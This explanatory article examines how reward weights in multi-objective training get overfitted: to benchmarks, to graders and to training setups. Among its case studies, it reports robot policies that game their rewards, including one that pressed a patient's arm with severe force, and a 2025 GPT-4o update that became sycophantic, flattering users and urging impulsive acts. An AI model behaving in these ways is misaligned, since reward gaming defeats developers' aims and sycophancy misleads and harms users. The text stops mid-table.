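The paper reports the results of every setting in its comparison, including those that did badly, so readers can make these distinctions. The researchers also used different graders for training and evaluation. During training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted and checked the claims, and the 8-billion-parameter base model judged which answer was better. For evaluation, the original VERISCORE models checked claims and GPT-4o judged helpfulness. The researchers' faster version of VERISCORE took under five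 seconds per answer instead of about two minutes, which made it practical to check claims during training.

Because the evaluation graders differ from the training graders, the gains are less likely to come from quirks of the training graders. The researchers call this only partial evidence because both claim checkers follow the same method, and they acknowledge that they had no human validation. Using separate graders also doesn't prevent the choice of weights from overfitting to the evaluation, because the researchers compared the five settings using the evaluation graders. A setting that happened to match GPT-4o's grading biases would have looked better in both the comparison and the final results.

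### Attribute weights tuned on a benchmark

Reinforcement learning for the factuality model ran on 40 high-end GPUs, with another 32 for the claim checker. When each run needs that much hardware, a developer can try only a few weight settings. Comparing weights inside a reward model takes far less compute. Some reward models score a response separately on several attributes, such as correctness and coherence, and combine the scores in a weighted sum. Once the developer has stored the separate scores, testing another setting only requires recomputing that sum. With ten attributes and weights in steps of 0.1 that sum to 1, there are 92,378 settings to try.

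*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, which each introduced a dataset of rated answers, searched for the best weights for multi-objective reward models on the benchmark dataset itself. It objects that this risks leaking information from the benchmark into the model, and that the number of possible combinations makes the search inefficient. Accuracy reported on the same benchmark will then tend to be too high. The chosen weights also affect any language model later trained with the reward model.

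Their alternative, ENCORE, calculates the weights from the ratings in the training data. The reward model covers ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding discrimination. The researchers first had a larger model rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs under each rule. They then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which measures how evenly the ratings spread over the possible values:

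H = −Σ p(z)·log p(z)

Here p(z) is the share of responses with rating z. The entropy is zero if every response has the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rule k then gets the weight

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/τ)

so rules with lower entropy count for more, and the constant τ determines how much more. With entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, two rules get weights of 0.62 and 0.38 at the default τ of 2, and 0.88 and 0.12 at a τ of 0.5.

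The method is based on a pattern in the two safety datasets that Li and colleagues used. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with people's choices between responses, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 across the ten rules. The researchers suggest that a rule with evenly spread ratings behaves much like random guessing.

ENCORE reached 88.5% accuracy on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks a good response above a bad one. Equal weights reached 85.5%, and a small neural network trained to set the weights reached 86.0%. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, ENCORE reached 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%.

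A rule can have high entropy and still be informative. Suppose a rule gives 1 to the response that people prefer in every pair and 0 to the other. It always agrees with people, but its ratings split evenly between two values, which is the highest entropy a yes/no rating can have. ENCORE would give it no more weight than any other yes/no rule, however inaccurate. The paper's theorem about high-entropy rules doesn't apply here, because it covers only rules that do not rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones.

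ENCORE removes most of the selection on the benchmark. Its formula does not use the benchmark's answers, and it leaves only one number to choose, τ, instead of ten weights. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose τ = 2. If they compared several values on RewardBench, some selection remains, but tuning one number allows much less overfitting to the benchmark than tuning ten.

The formula also leaves out the developer's priorities. It gives a rule on sexual content more weight than a rule on privacy if the first rule's ratings are more concentrated, whether or not the developer thinks that rule matters more. This may be acceptable for a reward model that only has to predict people's choices. A developer who wants to put privacy first has to adjust the weights by hand, and then needs data to judge the adjustment.

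### Rules that reset the weights during training

ENCORE calculates its weights once. Other methods recalculate them at every training step because a model learns some objectives sooner than others, so a weight that suits the start of training may not suit the end.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, base the weights on the coefficient of variation, which is a reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. At each step, their rule, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), works as follows:

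1. If a reward can be zero or negative, shift it so that all its values are positive.
2. Calculate each reward's coefficient of variation over all the answers in the current batch.
3. Divide each coefficient by the sum of the coefficients to get the reward's weight.
4. Apply the weights to the raw rewards under GRPO, or to the separately normalized advantages under GDPO, and continue training as usual.

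In an example modelled on one in the paper, four answers score 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97 on a reward the model has nearly mastered, and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on one it is only beginning to earn. The sums are 0.98, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97, so GRPO gives the first answer an advantage of 0 and the second +1.63. The first answer is the only one that made progress on the second reward, but it gets no reinforcement because a small fluctuation in the mastered reward cancels out its gain. The two rewards' coefficients of variation are about 0.02 and 1.73. If the rest of the batch looks the same, SAW gives the second reward 99% of the weight, and the first answer's advantage becomes +1.73.

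The saturation rule of Wang and colleagues instead multiplies the developer's weight for a reward by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's batch average, rescaled so that the lowest possible reward is 0 and the highest is 1. At γ = 0 the weights stay fixed, and the method is the same as GDPO.

To compare the two rules and ENCORE's entropy formula, suppose 40% of answers earn a yes/no reward for correctness, 95% earn one for format, and the developer has given the two rewards equal weights.

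| Rule | Share of weight on correctness | Share of weight on format |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy formula, τ = 2 | 44% | 56% |
| SAW | 84% | 16% |
| Saturation rule, γ = 0.25 | 65% | 35% |
| Saturation rule, γ = 0.75 | 87% | 13% |
| Saturation rule, γ = 1 | 92% | 8% |

The entropy formula shifts weight towards format, while SAW and the saturation rule shift it towards correctness. Li and colleagues treat widely spread ratings as a sign of guessing, whereas He and colleagues treat widely spread rewards as a sign that the model still has something to learn. Both can be right, since ENCORE ranks finished responses and SAW directs training. But a reward's spread can reflect noise or real differences in quality, and none of these formulas separates the two.

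None of these rules measures how much the developer wants an objective, either. For a yes/no reward that a share p of answers earn, SAW's coefficient equals √((1 − p)/p), so the reward that the fewest answers earn gets the most weight. The saturation rule gives a reward more weight the further its average is below the stated maximum. Both rules therefore direct training effort to where the model is weakest. This suits a developer who wants every objective fulfilled, but not one who would accept a minor objective being only half-learned.

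The scale on which a developer records a reward can also change its effective weight. If a judge's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, SAW's coefficient is 0.25. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same ratings have a mean of 3 and a coefficient of 0.33. He et al. acknowledge this limitation. The saturation rule similarly depends on the stated maximum. In one set of experiments by Wang et al., only an answer of zero length could earn the full reward for brevity, so under the rule, brevity always had room for improvement.

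The gains from SAW are modest. He et al. trained two small models to call software tools, and adding SAW to GRPO or GDPO raised overall accuracy on a public leaderboard by 0.1 to 1.0 points. They averaged four evaluation runs but don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smallest gains may be noise. In summarization, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 under GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 under GDPO. The same judge model scored the summaries in training and evaluation, so part of these gains may come from the trained model adapting to that judge.

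SAW's main practical advantage is its cost. It added less than 3% to the time per training step, while a rival method that compares the gradients of the separate rewards added at least 159%. (The researchers left out hypervolume-guided weighting, which scales all the rewards together according to progress on a Pareto front, because it does not set separate weights.)

Both SAW and the saturation rule multiply their result by a weight that the developer chooses, so neither removes the original choice. He and colleagues recommend using that weight to express priorities. In their experiments the priorities were equal, which is also a weight setting. The saturation rule adds the choice of γ, which can decide whether training encourages or discourages an answer. Suppose that in the case above, an answer has an advantage of +1.5 on format and −0.5 on correctness. With equal weights, its combined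 advantage is zero when

γ = ln(1.5/0.5) ÷ ln(0.60/0.05) ≈ 0.44

Below this value, training makes the answer more likely, and above it, less likely.

In practice, γ works much like a weight. Wang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards for correctness and brevity. Raising γ from 0.25 to 1 increased correctness from 47.6% to 54.0% and lowered the brevity reward from 0.986 to 0.899. They chose 0.75 as a compromise. A developer who picks a weight for brevity also has to judge this kind of trade-off by looking at results.

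The comparison of γ values used a three-billion-parameter model and the same five mathematics benchmarks as the main results. Average accuracy was 26.4% at γ = 0, 27.5% at 0.25, 28.0% at 0.5, 27.8% at 0.75 and 27.6% at 1. The differences among the nonzero values are small, and each value had only one training run. The main results for this model with two rewards use γ = 0.25, the lowest-scoring nonzero value, so they did not benefit from choosing the value with the best score.

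The choice of γ matters more when Wang and colleagues compare their rule with SAW. SAW has no exponent to adjust, so the saturation rule had more chances to produce a good result. On four mathematics benchmarks, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9% with the saturation rule at γ = 0.75 and 47.4% with SAW, and the answers were almost equally long. The standard deviations between training runs were 2.1 and 1.7 points, from only two runs with the saturation rule and three with SAW. The evidence that both rules improve on GDPO's fixed weights is stronger, since GDPO averaged 42.6%, though its answers were a little over half as long.

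Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in a reward by setting the brevity reward to zero for about 30% of answers, regardless of length. This makes the model seem worse at brevity than it is, which should mislead a rule that bases weights on room for improvement. Correctness fell by 2.1 points with the saturation rule at γ = 0.75 and by 2.3 with SAW, but by 5.9 with GDPO's fixed weights. It fell by 10.2 points, nearly the whole gain from training, with DVAO, which sets weights from the spread of the rewards. Each figure comes from a single training run, so this is only weak evidence that some of these rules withstand errors better than fixed weights and others worse.

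Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule from a condition for improvement. For a small training step of size η, the average of a reward r changes by approximately

η × covariance of r with the total score

A reward's average rises if answers with a high total also tend to score well on that reward, and falls if they tend to score badly. For example, if short answers tend to have high totals but are often wrong, accuracy falls while the total rises. The COVER method raises a reward's weight only when a covariance of this kind drops below a target. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a small Qwen2.5 model finished training with 43.5% accuracy under COVER and 35.8% under fixed weights.

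COVER is closer to a stated preference than SAW, because its targets are set so that no objective falls behind, but the developer still has to choose those targets. Which rule works best also depends on the model. Lu and Jiang compared nine existing methods of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With one Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly all of them while brevity and clarity improved. With a Qwen3 model of similar size, most of them improved all three. A developer therefore can't assume that a rule that did well on someone else's model will do well on their own. Comparing rules on a benchmark is also a form of selection, just as comparing weights is.

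### Language models that write and revise rewards

Developers can also have a language model do the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares methods of this kind on simulated robots. A language model writes several reward functions as code, and an algorithm trains a policy (the program that controls the robot) on each. The language model then revises the best reward based on the results, and the cycle repeats. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and the researchers think the later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, much as a developer would.

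Candidate rewards can produce policies that differ greatly in performance. In one search round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. A typical search in the study trained 40 policies, with eight rewards in each of five rounds.

Some methods, such as Eureka, automate selection on the benchmark by choosing among candidate rewards using a score supplied with it. On Meta-World, one of the four groups of tasks, this score is the same measure of success that the researchers report at the end. Other methods, such as RDA, never use the benchmark's score and instead have a vision-language model judge images of the robot at work.

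To find a better procedure, the researchers then tried 24 configurations, starting from RDA and varying such things as the prompt, the number of candidates per round and which stage of a trained policy to keep. Within each search, a vision-language model still chose the rewards without access to the benchmark's score. But the researchers compared the configurations by their success on four Meta-World tasks, so they were now using the benchmark to select the search procedure rather than the rewards within each search.

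They stopped at the 24th configuration, which they named ERA-U, because its success rate on the four tasks, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.21 higher than RDA's (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32). Stopping a search at the first large gain tends to overstate the gain. ERA-U also trained 40 policies per search, while most of the other configurations trained 24 to 30 to save computing time. The larger budget is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the first configuration had a similar budget and gained only 0.01.

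To check whether ERA-U had merely adapted to the four tasks, the researchers compared it with the published methods on 21 tasks. They included ERA-S, a variant that ranks rewards by each task's reference reward and had no further tuning. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when they excluded the four tasks, and when they excluded all seven tasks they say played a part in development.

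The list of seven development tasks may be incomplete. Before describing the search, the researchers report a study of 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and they say ERA-U builds on its findings. Four of those nine tasks remain in the ranking that is supposed to exclude development tasks. But the ranking also includes six tasks from two groups that appear in neither that study nor the search, so it still offers evidence that the improvement carries over to new tasks.

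Excluding development tasks doesn't help if the score is a poor measure of what the designer wants. In one study, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained robots, without knowing which method had trained each robot, and rated whether the robot completed the task and whether it moved as they would expect. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

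There were only two raters, both study authors, so their ratings are a rough guide to what people in general would think. The hand-written policies are stronger evidence, because anyone can see that rocking in place is not walking. A vision-language model does not solve the problem either. For poor policies, its ratings of how fully a robot had completed a task were about as close to the benchmark score as the human ratings were, but for the best policies they were roughly twice as far off. Such a judge is therefore least reliable when a method uses it to choose among the best candidates.

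The researchers suggest including natural movement in the objective or the feedback. That would require a grader for naturalness, and their two raters agreed much less about naturalness (correlation 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). If naturalness became another reward component, a developer or a language model would also have to choose its weight.

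## What it means to overfit a choice of weights

A developer has overfitted a choice of weights when the advantage that led to the choice does not carry over to the conditions the developer cares about. Those conditions can differ from the original comparison in several ways, and an advantage may survive one change but not another. For example, ERA-U still ranked highly on new robot tasks, even though the scores behind that ranking were a poor guide to natural movement. Researchers use "overfitting" for at least four different failures, each needing its own test.

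| What the weights fit | Definition | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | The gain comes from chance in which prompts the benchmark contains and how the model happened to answer them | Fresh prompts of the same kind |
| The mix of questions | The gain is real for questions like the benchmark's but not for the questions users ask | Other tasks |
| The grader | The gain reflects the grader's preferences and not the quality of the answers | Another grader, or people |
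| The training setup | The weights suit one model and algorithm but not others | Another algorithm or model size |

Fitting the sample is the only one of these failures that arises by chance, so it is the only one that adding more prompts of the same kind to the benchmark reduces.

### Fitting the sample of prompts

A benchmark's prompts are a sample from a much larger pool of similar prompts that its makers could have used. If a model wins a share p of comparisons on N prompts, the standard error of its win rate is

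σ = √(p(1 − p)/N)

With 500 prompts and a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides this noise into data noise, which comes from the sampling of prompts, and prediction noise, which arises because the model can answer the same prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next.

Noise of this size makes a single score uncertain, but the score is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of several scores is more likely to be too high, because picking the highest favors settings whose scores were raised by noise. Selection bias is the average amount by which the winning score overstates the true quality of the chosen setting.

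The bias is easiest to calculate when k weight settings are all equally good, with the same true score q. Suppose that their measured scores have a standard error of σ and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. With normally distributed noise, the score of setting i is then

Sᵢ = q + σ·(√ρ·Z₀ + √(1 − ρ)·Zᵢ)

where Z₀ and all the Zᵢ are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) uses the same decomposition. Z₀ is the luck that all the settings share, such as an unusually easy set of prompts, and Zᵢ is the luck of one setting alone. Since q and Z₀ are the same for every setting, the highest score belongs to the setting with the largest Zᵢ. Z₀ averages zero, so the expected bias is

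selection bias = m_k·σ·√(1 − ρ)

Here m_k is the average of the largest of k independent standard normal numbers. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to get results for correlated scores from those for independent ones. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral for m_k:

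m_k = k·∫ x·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. The result is 1.16 for five settings, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100. The common shortcut √(2 ln k) is too high for small searches. For four candidates it gives 1.67, while the correct value is 1.03, as Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out.

The table shows the bias, in percentage points, for a benchmark of 500 prompts on which every setting truly wins half its comparisons.

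| Settings compared | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

A developer who tries 100 equally good settings can therefore expect to report a spurious improvement of several points. The first few settings add most of this bias, and going from 30 to 100 adds about a point at most. The bias falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

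Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, prove that the same square-root rule holds for tied models whatever the pattern of correlations between them. They also give a way to estimate the bias without assuming that all pairs of scores are equally correlated:

1. Draw a random sample of m prompts from the benchmark's N, with m smaller than N and repeats allowed.
2. Rank the models on this sample, and record how far the winner's score on it exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark.
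3. Repeat this thousands of times, average the excess, and multiply by √(m/N) to adjust for the smaller sample.

A developer who has kept every setting's score on every prompt can apply this method to a choice of weights without training anything. The method treats the list of models, their answers and the judge's verdicts as fixed, so it leaves out the noise from generating new answers or rerunning the judge, and any bias from developers who adapt their entries to earlier results.

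### When the settings are not equally good

Real weight settings usually differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. Noise can't inflate the chosen setting's score more than it inflates the luckiest setting's score, so m_k·σ·√(1 − ρ) is an upper limit on the expected bias whatever the true qualities are. The limit also holds if the developer uses another selection rule, such as a compromise between precision and win rate. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise finds the largest bias for near-ties and small samples. When one option is clearly better, correcting for selection can add enough noise to do more harm than good.

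Hu and Tang's model gives a more realistic estimate. If e is the noise that the candidates do not share, which is σ√(1 − ρ) in the notation above, and s is the standard deviation of their true qualities, then the best-scoring candidate overstates its quality by an average of

m_k·e² ÷ √(s² + e²)

When s = 0, this is the formula for ties. The denominator is the expected spread of the measured scores, so a developer can estimate it from the results. For example, if five scores have a standard deviation of three times e, the expected bias is a third of the upper limit.

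### Shared prompts and adaptive search

Developers normally score all their settings on the same prompts, which makes ρ positive. If the prompts happen to be hard, every setting scores lower and the ranking stays the same. If each setting had its own prompts, a setting could rank first because its prompts were easy. Shared luck still makes the reported score less certain, but it doesn't raise the score on average.

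Wang's data suggest that ρ is typically about 0.5, in which case shared prompts reduce the bias by about 29%. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variance of the difference between two scores was usually about equal to the variance of one score. When both scores have variance σ², the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which equals σ² when ρ is 0.5. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so this value of ρ may not hold for win rates.

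Even when two settings produce nearly identical models, ρ is not close to 1, because each model's answers to the same prompts vary independently. Wang found that this prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in comparisons on shared prompts. Developers can reduce prediction noise by sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging the scores. For settings that behave alike, four answers per prompt would roughly halve the selection bias.

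The formula also assumes that the developer fixed the list of settings in advance. Developers often use the first results to decide what to try next, which can make the bias larger. Suppose a reward has ten weights, each of which can be low or high, and none of them affects true quality. Each choice still shifts the score on a particular set of prompts slightly by chance, and suppose these shifts add up. A developer who tries 11 random combinations and keeps the best gets an average bias of about 1.6σ. Another developer starts with every weight low, raises them one at a time and keeps each change that improves the score. This search also takes 11 evaluations, but it finds the highest-scoring of all 1,024 combinations, and its average bias is about 2.5σ.

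Adaptive overfitting is the part of a measured gain that comes from using a test set to make choices and would not appear on fresh data. It doesn't always grow at every step. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. Once a version had scored well partly by luck, later rewrites had to beat its inflated score. With 16 questions, rewrites accepted against such a version overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the model for fresh questions would predict. The luck already in the current version's score remained, however, and the final scores were still 13 to 20 points too high.

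k has to include every setting that could have become the final one, even those the developer abandoned early and never reported. A developer who publishes a table of five settings may have tried many more.

### An audit of the factuality study

As an example, we can apply these formulas to the main model's average win rate of 54.4% in the factuality study by Chen and colleagues, which used five weight settings and six benchmarks. The paper gives the sizes of five of the benchmarks. The sixth, Factory-Hard, has 421 questions, according to the paper that introduced it, *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025).

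| Benchmark | Questions | Win rate of main model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 250 | 65.2% | 3.0 |
| FAVA | 141 | 51.3% | 4.2 |
| AlpacaFact | 241 | 50.4% | 3.2 |
| Biography | 183 | 59.8% | 3.6 |
| Factory-Hard | 421 | 47.1% | 2.4 |
| FactBench-Hard | 532 | 52.8% | 2.2 |
| Average | 1,768 in total | 54.4% | 1.3 |

The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by six:

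√(3.0² + 4.2² + 3.2² + 3.6² + 2.4² + 2.2²) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.3

With five settings and uncorrelated scores, the largest expected selection bias is 1.16 × 1.3, or about 1.5 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.1 points. The reported win rate is 4.4 points above 50%, so subtracting even the largest expected bias would leave it at about 52.9%.

The actual bias is probably much smaller, because the five settings' win rates varied widely, from 36.9% to 54.4%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. With that spread, Hu and Tang's formula gives a bias of about 0.3 points, though five settings are too few for a precise estimate. If the researchers had tried 30 settings and reported only five, the upper limit would be 2.7 points, well below 4.4. Choosing among five settings therefore cannot account for the result.

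Making the same choice on a single benchmark could have produced a much larger bias. FAVA has a standard error of 4.2 points, so picking the best of five equally good settings on it could produce a bias of up to 4.9 points. The study is fairly well protected from this because it averaged over 1,768 questions.

This calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Training twice with the same weights gives two somewhat different models, and the study does not report how much they differ. A lucky training run produces a model that really is better, and fresh prompts would confirm its score, but another developer who used the same weights should expect a less lucky run. If training runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, for instance, the noise in each setting's score would be √(1.3² + 2²), or 2.4 points, and the largest bias would be 2.8 points. The expected win rate for a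 new run could then be as low as 51.6%, which is not clearly above 50%. So the evidence that this model is no less helpful than the base model is stronger than the evidence that the same weights would produce such a model again.

The audit also covers only new questions from the same six sources. It doesn't test whether the win rate would hold for other kinds of question, with human judges, or with another base model or training algorithm.

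### Fitting the mix of questions

A weight setting can be truly better on the mix of questions in a benchmark and worse on the mix users ask. Suppose one setting produces long, detailed answers that win 60% of comparisons on requests for an overview and 45% on narrow questions. Another setting wins 52% on both. On a benchmark where 80% of the prompts ask for an overview, the detailed setting wins 57% of comparisons and looks better. If only 30% of users' questions ask for an overview, the detailed setting wins 49.5% and is the worse choice. Adding more prompts to the benchmark in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong setting.

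Benchmarks for factual answers differ in this way. *FACTORY* (Chen et al.) contrasts its prompts with those of two older benchmarks, LongFact and FactBench-Hard. A typical LongFact prompt asks for an overview of the International Monetary Fund. A typical FACTORY prompt asks what difficulties a named football coach had in his first seasons at a particular club and how the team did in league and cup. In FactBench-Hard, 16% of the prompts contain words such as "best" or "top", which often call for an opinion rather than a fact. A reward for the number of correct claims is likely to suit the overview better than the question about the coach.

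The factuality study's helpfulness result depends noticeably on this mix. Without LongFact, the main model's average win rate over the other five benchmarks is 52.3%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, which is no longer clearly above 50%. LongFact was also the benchmark closest to the training data, because the researchers used questions from its non-test portion as examples when they generated their training prompts. That may be why the model did so well on it, or LongFact's broad questions may favour the kind of answer the model learned to give. Testing on new LongFact questions would not show which explanation is right, since the model would probably do well on them either way.

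Using several benchmarks, as this study did, gives some protection against overfitting, and reporting each score separately lets readers see how much the average depends on one type of question. The weights still need to be tested on a task that resembles the intended use and wasn't used to choose them.

### Fitting the grader

A grader makes random errors, which average out over many prompts, and systematic errors, which do not. Suppose people like the answers from two settings equally, but an automatic judge slightly favors bulleted lists and gives one setting three extra points. Testing on a million new prompts would not remove that difference. A developer who searches over many settings will therefore tend to find the one whose answers best match the judge's biases.

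The customer-support agent described earlier is a real example. Its developers' judge clearly preferred the version that did worse with live customers, so having the same judge evaluate more conversations would have confirmed the wrong choice.

Testing for this failure can take little compute, because the developer can have a different grader score the stored answers without retraining any model. If the ranking of the weight settings changes, at least one grader is unreliable for this purpose. If the ranking stays the same, that is weaker evidence of the graders' reliability than it seems, because two language models may favor the same kinds of answers.

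The factuality study leaves possible quirks of GPT-4o untested because it used GPT-4o to judge helpfulness both when comparing settings and in the final result. Human judges would provide a better check, but the researchers considered human fact-checking too expensive, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking the main model's answers to all 1,768 questions would cost about $7,000. Checking a random sample of 200 would cost $800 and could still reveal a large disagreement. These figures cover only fact-checking, and asking people which of two answers is more helpful would cost extra.

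### Fitting the training setup

Weights can also be overfitted when the developer measures quality perfectly. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, define this kind of overfitting formally. Let M be the true measure of success at the task. A learning context is the combination of an algorithm, its settings (such as the learning rate) and the environment in which the model learns. A reward r₁ is overfitted to a set of learning contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

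average M with r₁ in D₁ > average M with r₂ in D₁

average M with r₁ in D < average M with r₂ in D

where D is the wider range of learning contexts that matter. For example, suppose that weight setting A gives a true quality of 80 with GRPO on a small model and setting B gives 76. Over several algorithms and model sizes, A averages 66 and B averages 74. Setting A is then overfitted to GRPO on the small model.

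Since M is the true measure and both lines compare averages, chance in the prompts and errors in the grader do not affect this definition. The definition requires someone to decide what D contains. A developer who will only train one model with one algorithm loses nothing by choosing weights that suit that model and algorithm, but a researcher who publishes the weights as a recipe implicitly claims that they work more widely.

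The definition also matters for comparing algorithms. If a researcher tunes the weights for a new algorithm and then removes one part of it, a drop in performance may mean that the part is useful, or only that the weights were tuned to work with it. Booth and colleagues raise this problem for reinforcement learning in general, and in their experiments the ranking of rewards often changed completely from one learning context to another. A comparison between GRPO and GDPO has the same weakness if the researcher chose the weights using only one of them.

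Model size is an especially important part of the setup because developers often choose weights on a small model to save money and then train a larger one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied the effect of model size in simulated tasks such as controlling traffic. The paper uses "misweighting" to describe a reward that has the right objectives but gives them the wrong relative importance. In one case, the reward penalized lane changes too lightly, and true performance dropped suddenly when the model reached a certain size. Tests on smaller models would have given a developer little warning of the drop.

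This was the only one of their four misweighted rewards for which a larger model did worse on the true objectives, so a wrong weight does not always become harmful in larger models. In a fourth task, an Atari game, the harm appeared with longer training instead. Their models were far smaller than language models. But in the language-model experiments described earlier, a weight on brevity was safe at one size and failed at another, which also suggests that model size can affect whether a weight is harmful.

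Chen and colleagues used one base model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, so their study offers no evidence on whether μ = 0.1 would suit another model or algorithm. Testing this requires training again, which takes more compute than any of the other three checks.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the training rewards of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and released a version that did well in evaluations but badly in use. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

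OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

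Two changes that are harmless separately can combine badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sycophantic answer scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the primary reward. Adding a feedback reward that favors the sycophantic answer by 0.2 reduces the gap to 0.1, so training still discourages that answer. Halving the primary penalty instead reduces the gap to 0.15, which has the same result. With both changes, the sycophantic answer scores 0.05 higher than the honest one, so training encourages it.

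Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and the company decided to launch because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

Whether this counts as overfitting depends on which of the four failures the word refers to. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its evaluations were too small or that it had picked a lucky result. A trial with more users of the same kind would probably have looked just as good. A different mix of questions, such as one with more requests for personal advice, might have helped, but only if the grader had penalized flattery.

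Fitting the grader comes closest to describing what happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to the reward. If users tend to reward agreement, the training encouraged agreeable answers and the trial then counted them as an improvement. The expert testers were in effect a different grader, and some of them noticed a problem. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which suggests that the same users might have judged the model differently over a longer period.

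This also somewhat resembles fitting the training setup, since OpenAI had tested each change without the others. A weight that works well in one mixture of rewards can be wrong once the mixture changes.

But the main problem was that OpenAI's release evaluations did not measure sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it. Calling this overfitting is reasonable in the broad sense that the model improved on the evaluations and got worse in a way that mattered. In the narrower statistical sense the term is misleading, because it suggests that fresh test data would have solved the problem. Fresh data can show that a measured gain is false, but they cannot show that a quality has got worse if no evaluation measures it.

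The case is less conclusive about the reward weights. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the changes "may have played a part". It did not publish the weights or the results of training without the feedback signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed.

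## How much tuning on the test set changes results

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found that choosing training settings on the test set raised scores slightly and left the ranking of models almost unchanged. Booth and colleagues studied rewards instead, and found that those that worked well in one training setup often worked badly in another.

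### Choosing settings on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues studied hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the learning rate. A reward weight is also a setting of this kind, though they did not test any. They worked with classifiers of images and text, and each of their runs had four steps:

1. Draw a training set at random from a pool of examples, and split the unused examples into a validation half and a test half of equal size.
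2. Choose 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a model with each.
3. Find the model with the highest accuracy on the validation half and the model with the highest accuracy on the test half.
4. Compare the accuracy of these two models on the test half.

They did this 30 times for each of eight model architectures on each of five benchmarks, which required 36,000 trained models. Their measure of overfitting is

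gap = A(λ_test, test half) − A(λ_val, test half)

where A is accuracy, λ_test is the combination that did best on the test half and λ_val is the one that did best on the validation half. The gap can't be negative, because λ_test has the highest test accuracy by definition. It is zero when both rules pick the same combination.

| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Average gap, by architecture (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs with no gap |
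|---|---|---|---|---|
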